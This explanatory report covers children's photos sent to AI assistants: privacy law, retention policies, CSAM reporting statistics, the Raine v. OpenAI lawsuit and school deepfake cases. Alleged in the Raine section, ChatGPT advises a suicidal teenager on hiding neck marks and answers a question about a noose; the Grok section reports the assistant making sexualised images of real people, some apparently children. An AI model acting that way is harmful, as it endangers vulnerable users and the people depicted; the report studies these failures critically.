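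Some information gets special protection, and a company needs an additional justification to use it. A photo of a face becomes specially protected biometric data only when software processes it to uniquely identify the person. Estimating that the brother looks about six would not normally meet that test, but matching his face against a database would.

Photos of injuries are different because the law specially protects health information, whatever technology the company uses. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that a web page mentioning a colleague's injured foot contained health data. A photo of a cut, sent from a named account with a question about stitches, is very likely health data too. Even the worksheet photo could contain health data if the brother had his arm in a cast.

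Companies usually justify handling health data by obtaining explicit consent. Another justification covers emergencies in which the person cannot consent, and it may apply to a child who is bleeding severely but not to one with an ordinary rash. A company that answers health questions from teenagers therefore needs a clear consent process, written in words they understand. Without one, the safest choice under privacy law is to refuse the photo, even though that could be the worst response for the child.

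| Part of the picture | COPPA, if the sender is under 13 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | Personal information | Personal data |
| School crest | Only when combined with an identifier | Personal data if it relates to an identifiable child |
| Brother's face | Personal information | Personal data, specially protected if software uses it to identify him |
| Coordinates of the house | Personal information | Personal data |
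| Visible injury | No special category | Usually specially protected health data |

### The UK Children's Code

The Children's Code, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains how data-protection law applies to online services that under-18s are likely to use. Its 15 standards include putting the child's best interests first, collecting as little data as possible and switching location tracking off by default. The ICO and the courts take the code into account, although breaking it is not an offence in itself.

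Whether the code applies depends on who is likely to use the service. An assistant that limits accounts to adults, as Claude does, could still fall under the code if many teenagers use it. This test is stricter than COPPA's actual-knowledge test because not knowing any individual child's age does not exempt a company.

The code also requires a data protection impact assessment, in which the company describes what it will do with children's data, identifies the risks and decides how to reduce them. For photo uploads, a useful assessment would cover whether the app removes location coordinates, who can see a flagged picture and how long each copy is kept. The company should complete it before launch, when the design is still easy to change.

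The ICO applied this requirement to an AI assistant in October 2023, when it issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap over My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat. It believed that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users aged 13 to 17. Snap produced a more thorough assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a fine. The case shows that a regulator can demand a proper assessment without first proving that a child was harmed.

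In 2025, Italy's privacy regulator fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because it found that Luka had no adequate legal basis for using people's data and no effective way to keep minors out.

### How long companies keep a picture

Company policies determine much of what happens to a worksheet after the chat. The retention periods below for Google, Anthropic and Meta come from their consumer policies at the end of 2025. The companies revise these often, so parents may need to check the current versions.

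| | Storage | Training | Human review | Flagged material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user opts out | Authorised staff and contractors, for purposes such as investigating abuse | Longer where security or the law requires it |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default, or up to 72 hours with activity saving off | Yes, while activity saving is on | A sample of chats | Reviewed chats for up to three years |
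| Anthropic (Claude, adults only) | Until deletion, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | Only if the user allows it | Limited staff, mainly for safety | Up to two years, and safety scores for up to seven |
| Meta (Meta AI) | No single fixed period | Yes | Possible, including by contractors | No separate fixed period |

Google's three-year period applies to every chat that its reviewers have seen, including harmless ones, and deleting the chat does not remove the reviewed copy. Google disconnects that copy from the user's account, which can protect the user when the chat is typed text, but a photo of the worksheet would still show the girl's name, school and brother.

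A moderation error can affect privacy by causing a company to keep a photo longer. Under its policy, Anthropic may keep a photo of a rash for up to two years if a classifier wrongly flags it, whereas it normally deletes an unflagged photo within 30 days of the user deleting the chat. Engineers can use some wrongly flagged photos to improve the classifier, but a company could get much of that benefit by deleting the photo and keeping the classifier's score and a reviewer's short description ("rash on thigh, medical question").

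Meta's policy gives users the least certainty about timing. Since December 2025, Meta has also used conversations with its AI to personalise advertising in most countries, though not in the EU or the UK. Contractors who rated Meta's chatbot conversations told Business Insider in 2025 that they regularly saw personal details, including selfies. A child who sends a picture to an assistant is unlikely to realise that contractors may see it or that the company may use the conversation for advertising.

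### Leaks and court orders

Mistakes can make private chats public despite a company's retention policy. In August 2025 Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's assistant. Users had pressed a "share" button, which created a public web page, apparently without realising that anyone could find it through a search. Some pages included files that users had uploaded. ChatGPT had a similar problem that summer, and OpenAI removed the option that let search engines find shared chats.

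Children's conversations have leaked too. WIRED reported in January 2026 that Bondu, which makes an AI-enabled soft toy, had left about 50,000 chat logs open to anyone with a Google account. The company secured the logs quickly after researchers alerted it. Age checks also create a risk. In October 2025, Discord said that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a supplier. Many of those users had sent the photos to dispute a decision about their age.

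A court can also stop a company from deleting chats. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats from most consumer accounts, including chats that users had chosen to erase. OpenAI objected that this overrode its privacy promises. Its duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved.

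The newspaper wanted only evidence about its articles, but when a child deleted an embarrassing conversation during those months, ChatGPT did not erase it as it normally would. No setting in the app could have prevented this, which is a good reason for a service to collect less data.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Bankruptcy can transfer stored chats to a different company. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company had already barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters in 2025. However, it still held their old conversations.

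Character.AI's first proposed buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was a new company with an undisclosed backer, and it offered $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported that the deal depended on a court order allowing users' chats to be transferred without asking for their consent again. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the judge let the bid go forward on condition that Character.AI named the backer, which was the investment firm Octave Advisors. Harrison Dupré later reported that the court also appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who reviews how a sale would affect customers' privacy.

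A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to users registered as minors. The coalition argued that the proposed terms would let the buyer ignore deletion requests and resell the data. It wanted children's chats excluded from any sale.

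The data for sale includes IP addresses and, for users Character.AI had flagged, risk scores. The attorneys general did not list uploaded pictures among it. A company may create a risk score to get help to a suicidal teenager, but a later owner of the data could misuse the stored score. Moderation records therefore need the same protection as the chats.

After the auction, Character.AI announced better terms for minors. The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs, offered more than $32 million and would not receive under-18 users' accounts or associated data, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Adults' chat histories would move with the platform so that they could keep using it. Character.AI disputed descriptions of the deal as a sale of user data to a data buyer. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026 and must approve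 the sale before it can close.

Excluding minors is a substantial concession, but it protects only the minors Character.AI has identified. If 5% of the other 18.9 million US accounts belonged to teenagers who entered a false age, the buyer would receive about 945,000 minors' chat histories. The announcement also included no promise to delete the excluded data, so the court should ask who will hold it and for how long.

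COPPA helps only a little here, although the attorneys general cited it. Character.AI accepted users from age 13, so most of its registered minors were presumably too old for COPPA's protection. State laws can cover some of what COPPA doesn't. The Texas Attorney General has investigated Character.AI under a state law that bars digital services from selling or sharing a minor's identifying information without a parent's permission. Kentucky has sued the company, alleging that it violated child-safety and data-protection law. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot.

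### When a company must both delete and keep

COPPA gives the 12-year-old's mother the right to have the company erase the worksheet chat, and nothing prevents the company from doing so. Her request is harder to satisfy if the same account contains a picture that the company has reported as CSAM, because US law requires the company to preserve the contents of the report for a year.

In the US, the two duties are fairly easy to reconcile. COPPA lets a company keep a child's information for as long as a stated purpose reasonably requires, and complying with another law is such a purpose. The company can move the reported material to a locked archive and tell the mother that it had to keep some records. It should still erase the rest of the account, including the worksheet.

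The conflict between deleting a picture and preserving it is harder to resolve when the child is in the EU. The GDPR allows a company to refuse deletion when it has a legal obligation to keep the data, but the obligation must come from EU law or a member state's law. An American company that preserves a French teenager's picture because of a US statute therefore needs another justification, such as its legitimate interest in fighting abuse or the need to defend a legal claim. Either might justify keeping the picture for one year, but both become weaker if the company chooses to keep it longer, as US law allows.

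If a reviewer decides that a flagged bath photo is innocent and the company makes no report, no preservation duty begins. The company should return the picture to its ordinary deletion schedule and remove any mark against the account.

Data minimisation can also make it harder to rescue a child. Removing coordinates from every upload protects the girl with the worksheet from anyone who later obtains the picture. But if another child sends a photo while being held by an abuser, the coordinates could lead the police to the house. Removing them by default is still the better rule, because ordinary photos vastly outnumber such emergencies and the company usually has an IP address that investigators can trace. An assistant could also ask a child in danger to share their location.

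### Privacy and the scanning of every upload

To find the few illegal pictures, a service has to check every picture, including harmless ones such as a photo of a worksheet. On an encrypted messaging app, this means inspecting conversations that the company otherwise cannot read. An assistant's model already has to process each picture to answer the user's question, so an automatic check is much less intrusive there. The privacy objection is stronger when the check leads to something new, such as a stranger looking at the photo, longer storage or a report to the authorities.

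Privacy law treats hash matching and classifiers differently because hash matching reveals almost nothing about a picture that is not on a list, while a classifier produces an inference about every picture it scores. In 2022 the EU's data protection authorities criticised the proposed CSAM regulation partly because of the error rates of tools that look for new material. Under the GDPR, a company that uses a classifier on every upload should be able to show that hash matching alone would miss too much, and that it has limited the harm from wrong flags.

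The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and its introductory text says such decisions should not concern a child. Blocking one picture is probably not significant enough. Reporting a 15-year-old to the authorities surely is, and permanently banning them from a service they rely on for schoolwork might be. A company can avoid most of this problem by having a trained person decide whether to report or ban someone. That justifies the intrusion of human review in those cases, but not for a worksheet or an ordinary selfie.

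## What company and hotline figures show

OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, about 79 times as many. These counts are the main regular public record of how often AI companies find suspected CSAM, but much of this rise is unrelated to how common abuse is.

### OpenAI's counts

| Period | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
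| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. It shows only the latest half-year, so the table has a gap for the second half of 2025.

OpenAI may send several reports about one user, and it counts a picture again if it turns up in another account, so neither column counts people or distinct pictures. OpenAI also counts supplements, which add information about the most serious cases, such as ongoing abuse. In early 2025 there were 468 more reports than pieces of content, so at least that many reports had no content of their own.

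### Taking the eightyfold rise apart

*OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (Varner, 2025), a WIRED article, lists possible explanations for the increase. ChatGPT had about four times as many weekly users as a year earlier. OpenAI said it had also introduced more ways to upload images and invested in its capacity to review cases. Varner adds that a company's count of reports can rise because it changes its automated detection or its reporting criteria. According to Ars Technica, which republished the article, OpenAI's "content" includes requests for CSAM as well as uploads, so a typed prompt can count as a piece of content.

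The published numbers allow a rough decomposition. Pieces of content rose 23-fold, far less than reports did. The remaining factor of about 3.5 comes from the fall in pieces per report. OpenAI may have started to report each picture separately, or the few users it caught in 2024 may have uploaded many pictures each. Dividing the 23 by the fourfold growth in users leaves 5.7:

79 ≈ 3.5 (fewer pieces per report) × 4 (more users) × 5.7 (everything else)

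"Everything else" covers new upload features, extra reviewers, better detection, changed criteria and any real increase in abuse per user. The published data don't show how much each of these contributed. The factor of four is also approximate, because it is based on ChatGPT's weekly users rather than the number of pictures they sent.

OpenAI could narrow down the possible causes by publishing how many images people upload, how many its tools flag and how many its reviewers confirm. To tell whether abuse itself has changed, it would also need to run the same version of its tools on a random sample of uploads every six months, because a rise in the figures can come from either more abuse or a better classifier.

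Reports rose by a further 69% between early 2025 and early 2026, this time with no change in pieces per report. The next counts will be harder to compare. The new ChatGPT warnings could lower the total if they replace some reports. Newsroom America reported that OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a programme in which companies share signals about child exploitation across platforms. That could raise the total. OpenAI warns in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that its moderation data may not be comparable between periods or services.

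### What other AI companies publish

Anthropic's counts have also risen steeply. The company reported 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, *Platform Security*, 2025) and 613 in the first half of 2025. It reported 5,005 in the second half of 2025, and by then it was using classifiers as well as hash matching (Anthropic, 2026). For the first half of 2026, it counted reports instead of pieces of content, and the total was 15,079 (Anthropic, 2026).

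It also split that total by method. Hash matching produced 12,614 reports and the classifier for new material 2,018. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers. These figures add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic does not explain the difference. The classifier accounts for only 13% of the reports, so its introduction cannot explain most of the growth since early 2025. Hash matching alone now produces about 20 times as many reports as there were pieces of content reported then. More users, more uploads, longer hash lists or wider scanning could all have contributed to the growth.

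The split matters for minors because a newly taken nude selfie would normally be among the classifier's 2,018 reports, not the hash matches. OpenAI does not break down its totals this way.

xAI, the company behind the assistant Grok, reports more than either of them. In a letter to the US Senate, Fernández (2026), an xAI executive, gave more than 135,000 reports for 2025 and more than 127,000 for 2026 by 22 April. That is about three times the previous year's daily rate. However, by 10 January xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with fuller details, and Fernández did not specify whether the 2026 total includes them. If those users account for all of the 2025 reports, xAI filed nearly five reports per user.

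Runway, which makes AI video tools, is at the other extreme. According to McDowell (2026) in *Our Approach to Child Safety*, the company made 516 reports in 2025, and its staff review everything the tools flag and report only what they confirm. Google publishes its total number of reports but not the share that involves AI, so nobody outside the company can tell how many come from Gemini.

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies by safety. Runway's low number could reflect a smaller service, fewer offenders, stricter review or weaker detection. ROOST says that hotline figures measure detection and reporting rates, not the true volume of abuse, and expects reports to rise as more organisations get good tools, even if abuse does not. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to NCMEC, but only just over 300 reported in 2025, and five of them sent more than 75% of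 the reports.

### A million reports that came from training data

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025. It linked 1.5 million of them to generative AI, compared with 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. Most of the 1.5 million had nothing to do with anyone using an assistant. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page divides them as follows:

| Kind of report | Number in 2025 |
|---|---:|
| Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
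| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users who engaged with or altered a CSAM file, no text prompt included | over 145,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file with a text prompt to try to generate CSAM | over 30,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |
| Unclear how AI was involved | over 133,000 |

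Amazon scanned pictures from the public web before using them to train its models. A spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) said about 99.97% of the company's reports came from such outside training data. Together with the 12,000 reports from other companies, training data therefore makes up about three-quarters of the AI-related total.

Almost all of Amazon's reports were also wrong. Amazon (2026) told the Senate that its scans had detected 1,098,047 instances of possible CSAM in 2025. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 and found that the other 99.60% were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

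The scans used hash matching, which normally makes few mistakes, but Amazon deliberately chose what it called an "over-inclusive threshold", accepting loose matches to avoid missing anything. It has not published how many pictures it scanned, so its false-positive rate is unknown. If it scanned 10 billion, only about one in 9,000 was a false match, even though precision was 0.4%. No user had uploaded these pictures, so nobody lost an account. An assistant that used the same threshold on children's photos and skipped human review could wrongly report many families.

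The public misread these reports for months. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, traces the confusion to the "Generative AI" checkbox on NCMEC's form. A company might tick it for a newly generated image, a typed request, a known abuse picture uploaded to a chatbot, or a known picture in training data. The total jumped to 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Amazon filed 380,000 of those reports, none of which involved AI-generated material, but The New York Times described the increase as a flood of AI-made images.

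The earlier totals may have the same flaw. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If Amazon ticked the box on all of them, they made up nearly half of that year's total of 67,000. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking NCMEC to define a "generative AI nexus".

The checkbox also misses many AI-generated images and videos. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff categorised more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them had marked just over 11,000.

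Childlight, a child-safety research institute, now uses a total of more than 400,000 for 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). This is roughly the number left after subtracting Amazon's reports, and a much better starting point than 1.5 million. But NCMEC's other categories add up to only about 330,000, which leaves about 70,000 reports outside all of them, apart from any effect of rounding.

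The 145,000 reports about users who engaged with or altered a file are the closest available figure to a count of abuse images sent to AI services. NCMEC adds them to the next two categories in the table and describes the total of 182,000 as involving "offenders". That total could easily include a 15-year-old who uploaded her own nude to ask for help. If the company's report left out her question, NCMEC would have no text showing why she sent the picture.

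### What happened after referral

NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it contains enough information for the police to act on, and "informational" if it doesn't or if the picture has gone viral and NCMEC has seen it many times. Neither label means that a picture was or wasn't illegal. For 2025, NCMEC counts 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. These add up to 2 million more than the number of reports it received, so they cannot be simple shares of the total.

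German figures come closer to an answer. The federal criminal police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and counted 106,353 of them, or 52%, as criminally relevant under German law (BKA, 2025). The German government's answer to a parliamentary question puts the 2023 figure at 89,336 (Bundestag, 2025), just under half of the 180,287 reports the police received that year.

The German figure doesn't mean that companies are wrong half the time, because they report under US law, which differs from German law in places. For instance, German law exempts certain pictures that teenagers make consensually for their own private use. A report can also concern grooming and contain no picture. The figure covers every company that reports to NCMEC, and Meta's apps send by far the most reports, so the figure for an AI assistant could be much better or much worse.

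There are far fewer cases than reports. heise online's *Sexual abuse* quotes the head of the federal police, Holger Münch, as saying that his office passed on about 16,000 cases from the 2024 reports to state authorities. Several reports may belong to one case, so the other 90,000 relevant reports weren't necessarily useless.

Irish police used a more informative method. Of 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020, they confirmed 852 (20%) as CSAM and found that 471 (11%) were not, according to figures that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained. The other two-thirds were in neither group, so the share that did not contain CSAM could be anywhere from 11% to 80%. The figures also predate ChatGPT.

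In the US, the published complaints are mostly about missing information. The Washington Times (2026) reported that police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because the reports contained too little information to open an investigation. More than 90% of xAI's reports were at first impossible to act on for the same reason, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. These percentages are not error rates either, because a report with no location can still contain a genuine abuse image.

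Some of the complaints concern wrong reports. NCMEC told the committee that TikTok routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation. It also criticised Meta for false positives from an "adult classifier", which looks for users who may be lying about their age. A wrong guess about someone's age can therefore lead to a report that the police receive, as well as put that person in the wrong version of an app.

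According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon has since started having people review detections from the public web before it reports them, and xAI has started including relevant image-generation prompts in its reports. Amazon's change alone could cut the AI-related total for 2026 by about a million, even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

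### Minors, missed images and mistaken bans

None of these AI companies publishes how many of the people it reported were minors. A company may have an age or a predicted age for the account, and NCMEC's analysts estimate the ages of the children in the pictures, but the sender is often not the child in the picture. NCMEC does count reports from victims themselves, and it received more than 5,700 in 2025. Those came through its public form, so they provide no information about children who showed a picture to an assistant first.

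Report counts also don't show how many images a service missed. A service that reported 1,000 abuse images would have a recall of 91% if it missed 100 and 10% if it missed 9,000, but its transparency report would look the same in both cases.

Anthropic publishes the closest thing to a figure for wrongful bans. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts for all reasons, received about 398,000 appeals and reversed about 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, up from 3% in the previous half-year. These percentages are not error rates for photos, because the bans cover everything from spam to use in unsupported countries, and many people who lose an account by mistake never appeal. A teenager banned over a nude selfie may be too ashamed to appeal, and on Claude would also have to explain why a minor had an account.

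OpenAI does not publish the number of bans or appeals alongside its child-safety counts. Its EU report uses a standard template for account restrictions, but OpenAI counts warnings there under "suspension", so that category includes users who kept their access. The EU asked companies for their numbers of errors and user complaints under its temporary rules on scanning messages, so a regulator can ask for such data. Equivalent reports for assistants would need to list CSAM bans separately, with the number that users appealed and the number that reviewers reversed.

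## Cases of missed danger and of innocent pictures flagged

Lawsuits and news investigations can provide details about individual children that company totals mostly lack. The fullest account concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who sent ChatGPT photos of his injuries in the weeks before he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Most of what is publicly known comes from the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, so it consists of one side's allegations.

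### The photos in Raine v. OpenAI

Raine started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. By late autumn he was writing about loneliness and anxiety, and by December about suicide.

On 24 March 2025 he told ChatGPT that he had just tried to kill himself. He uploaded a photo of marks on his neck and asked whether anyone would notice them. The reply described the marks as noticeable and suggested a way to hide them. He later wrote that he had tried to let his mother see them, and that she had said nothing.

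On 4 April he sent photos of bleeding wounds on his wrists. ChatGPT gave first-aid advice, but when he played the wounds down, the conversation moved on to his depression. He then sent another photo and asked whether he should get the wounds checked. ChatGPT suggested medical attention and added "I'm here with you".

In the early hours of 11 April he sent a photo of a noose and asked about it. ChatGPT answered the technical question and offered to talk about what was behind it. When he made his purpose clearer, ChatGPT replied, in part, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it". He died a few hours later.

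The family's account mixes what the model recognised, how a moderation tool scored the picture, and what the service did. These are easier to assess separately.

| Photo | What the model recognised | Moderation score, as alleged | What the service did, as alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck marks, 24 March | A visible injury | None given | Continued the conversation |
| Wrist wounds, 4 April | Fresh wounds that needed care | None given | Continued, with first-aid advice and a suggestion to see a doctor |
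| Noose, 11 April | The object, and then its purpose | 0% for self-harm | Continued the conversation |

Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's image recognition correctly identified the injuries in the first two sets of photos. ChatGPT's replies support this, since they discuss the injuries. But the lawyers give no moderation score for those photos to compare with the zero for the last one. ChatGPT's reply to the last photo discussed the noose, so the zero doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed to recognise it.

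The family also alleges that the moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50%, including 23 above 90%, so a safeguard that started only at 90% would have applied to just 23 messages. The number of flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. According to the complaint, the flags never stopped a conversation.

The family alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details for later chats, had recorded that he was 16, so missing age information was apparently not the problem.

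### Why the last photo might have scored zero

One possible explanation is that the tool scored the photo without the conversation. OpenAI's general moderation model can take a picture with or without text, and if a service submitted only the photo, the model would have had none of the previous months' messages. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI accepts that a request can look ordinary by itself but mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI published that a year after Raine's death, and it concerns conversations in general, not the scoring of pictures, so it makes the explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

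Another possibility is that the picture did not fit the category. The self-harm categories mainly cover acts and stated intentions, and a photo of an object with nobody in it contains neither. A strict reading of the definitions would allow a low score. But a model also learns from examples, and one would expect an object so closely associated with suicide to score above zero.

The tool may also have made a mistake. In the test described earlier, it missed about 85% of self-harm pictures at a threshold of 0.5. The family's lawyers cite an OpenAI figure of up to 99.8% accuracy for detecting self-harm, but overall accuracy is a poor guide here because if two messages in a thousand concerned self-harm, a tool that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate.

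The two sides could investigate this with existing technology by scoring the photo alone, then with the message he sent, then with several earlier messages. If the score rose sharply once the text was included, missing context would be the likely cause. If it stayed near zero, the category or the model's training would be a better explanation. They would need to use the version of the tool that was running in April 2025.

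### Why nobody stepped in

The record best supports the explanation that a self-harm flag did not trigger any strong action by the service. Since 23 messages scored above 90% without stopping a conversation, a high score for the last photo probably would not have stopped one either.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said that small teams of reviewers examined conversations in which a user planned to hurt others, and could refer an imminent threat to the police. For users who might hurt themselves, the company said it trained the model to respond with empathy and suggest a crisis line, and blocked replies that broke its rules. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That choice is defensible because a police visit can frighten or endanger someone in crisis, but the post described no other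 way for a flagged photo to reach a person who could help.

In the same post, OpenAI admitted that its system had missed some content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". OpenAI did not mention photos that users upload, so the admission is only indirect evidence about the zero.

Edelson PC presents the scores as what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time of the chats, but its lawyers may have produced them later by running Raine's messages and photos through OpenAI's moderation model. Any developer can use that model for free, and the family found the chats on Raine's devices after his death. If so, the 377 flags show what the model could have detected, not that OpenAI detected it and did nothing. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, which suggests that some live scoring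 took place, though not necessarily with the same model or thresholds.

The replies to the photos don't depend on any of this. If the quotations are accurate, the model recognised the injuries during the conversation, but the service had no effective way to bring in another person.

The reason for the model's reply is less clear. The family blames changes to OpenAI's rules for the model. According to the complaint, those rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content until May 2024. OpenAI then told it to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and not to leave the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI removed self-harm from the list of prohibited content and instead told the model to take extra care.

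Going back to refusals would not have solved the problem, because refusing to discuss the photos of Raine's wrist wounds would have left him without first-aid advice. ChatGPT's reply was reasonable for a single photo from a stranger, but ChatGPT already had weeks of messages about earlier attempts and had no need to ask how the injury happened. It should have urged him to get medical help that night and to wake an adult, and kept urging him when he made light of the injury.

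Long conversations may have made such replies less likely. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. Edelson PC cites OpenAI's test results for GPT-4o, the model Raine used. When asked for self-harm instructions, the model gave acceptable answers 100% of the time in single-question tests but 73.5% of the time in tests with several turns. These tests covered requests for instructions, so they don't measure how well the model responds to a photo of an injury.

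OpenAI has since changed the system to use safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one chat to later ones for a limited time. In May 2026 it reported that safe responses in its suicide and self-harm tests had improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. It did not publish the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and the first would leave far more children with a bad answer.

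### OpenAI's defence and the state of the case

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argued ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. OpenAI also argued that he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used ChatGPT. The complaint partly supports this, since it quotes him as writing that he had been suicidal since about age 11.

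The figure of 100 is compatible with the family's account, because a model can suggest a helpline many times and still answer questions it should not. Repeated suggestions might also lose their effect, particularly if the conversation otherwise carries on as before.

According to Gizmodo, OpenAI also argued that its rules barred Raine from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm, or getting around its safety measures. The complaint does describe him giving a fictional purpose after ChatGPT had resisted a question, although the family alleges that ChatGPT had suggested such a purpose itself. This defence is weakest for the photos, because a teenager who sends a picture of his own fresh wounds has not disguised anything.

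Outsiders cannot yet check the quotations against the full record. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) describes the family's quotations as selective and says the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. The transcripts could show what Raine and ChatGPT wrote, but the court would need OpenAI's internal logs to find out how the company's live systems scored the photos.

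On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge combined the case with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge took over (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported combining the lawsuits, and Raine's father opposed it. By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

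One central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Product liability law can make a company responsible for a defective design even if the company was not careless, but OpenAI argues that this law does not apply because ChatGPT is a service. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible, so the allegations about Raine's photos remain unproven.

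The newest of these cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after the boy asked whether he should kill himself. The San Francisco Focal describes only failures involving text, so the case doesn't show how the service handles pictures. If the allegations are true, they suggest that conversations like Raine's could still continue a year later, after OpenAI had introduced parental alerts.

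### Classmates' photos

In Raine's case, the picture itself was a sign of danger. When a pupil uploads a classmate's photo to make a fake nude, the picture may be an ordinary holiday snap or yearbook portrait, and the harm comes from the request.

The best-documented school cases involve specialised nudification apps. In 2023 boys in Almendralejo, Spain, used one on pictures of more than 20 girls, and in 2024 a youth court sentenced 15 minors to a year's probation. That same year, a school district in Beverly Hills, California, expelled five pupils over fake nudes of 16 classmates. In December 2024 prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged two teenage boys over 347 fake pictures and videos of about 60 girls.

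These cases show that pupils make such pictures and that a few pupils can harm many others. They are weak evidence about general assistants, because the makers of an app for undressing people in photos have no reason to block these requests, whereas ChatGPT's image system checks the request, the uploaded photo and the result.

The Associated Press reported in 2025 that fake nudes of a 13-year-old Louisiana girl and her friends had spread around her school. Adults at the school initially doubted that the pictures existed. She hit a boy she accused of showing them to others, and the school expelled her. A girl in that position might well ask an assistant for advice and upload one of the fakes as proof. The service would need to consider her message to distinguish her from whoever made the image.

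Grok, xAI's assistant, is the main example of a general assistant that produced such images on a large scale. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X replied to photos of people and asked Grok to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly. Some of the people in the photos were children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group scaled up from a random sample of 20,000 pictures, in which it found roughly 100 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Chance alone could make the estimate about 20% too high or too low, and judging age by appearance adds more error. Even so, there is little doubt that thousands of such images existed.

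Official bodies responded quickly. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026, California's attorney general announced one into xAI two days later, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January. Opening an investigation shows that officials suspect a company of breaking the law, but doesn't establish that it did. More direct evidence came from the IWF, whose analysts had found sexual images of girls who appeared to be 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum, where users claimed to have made them with Grok.

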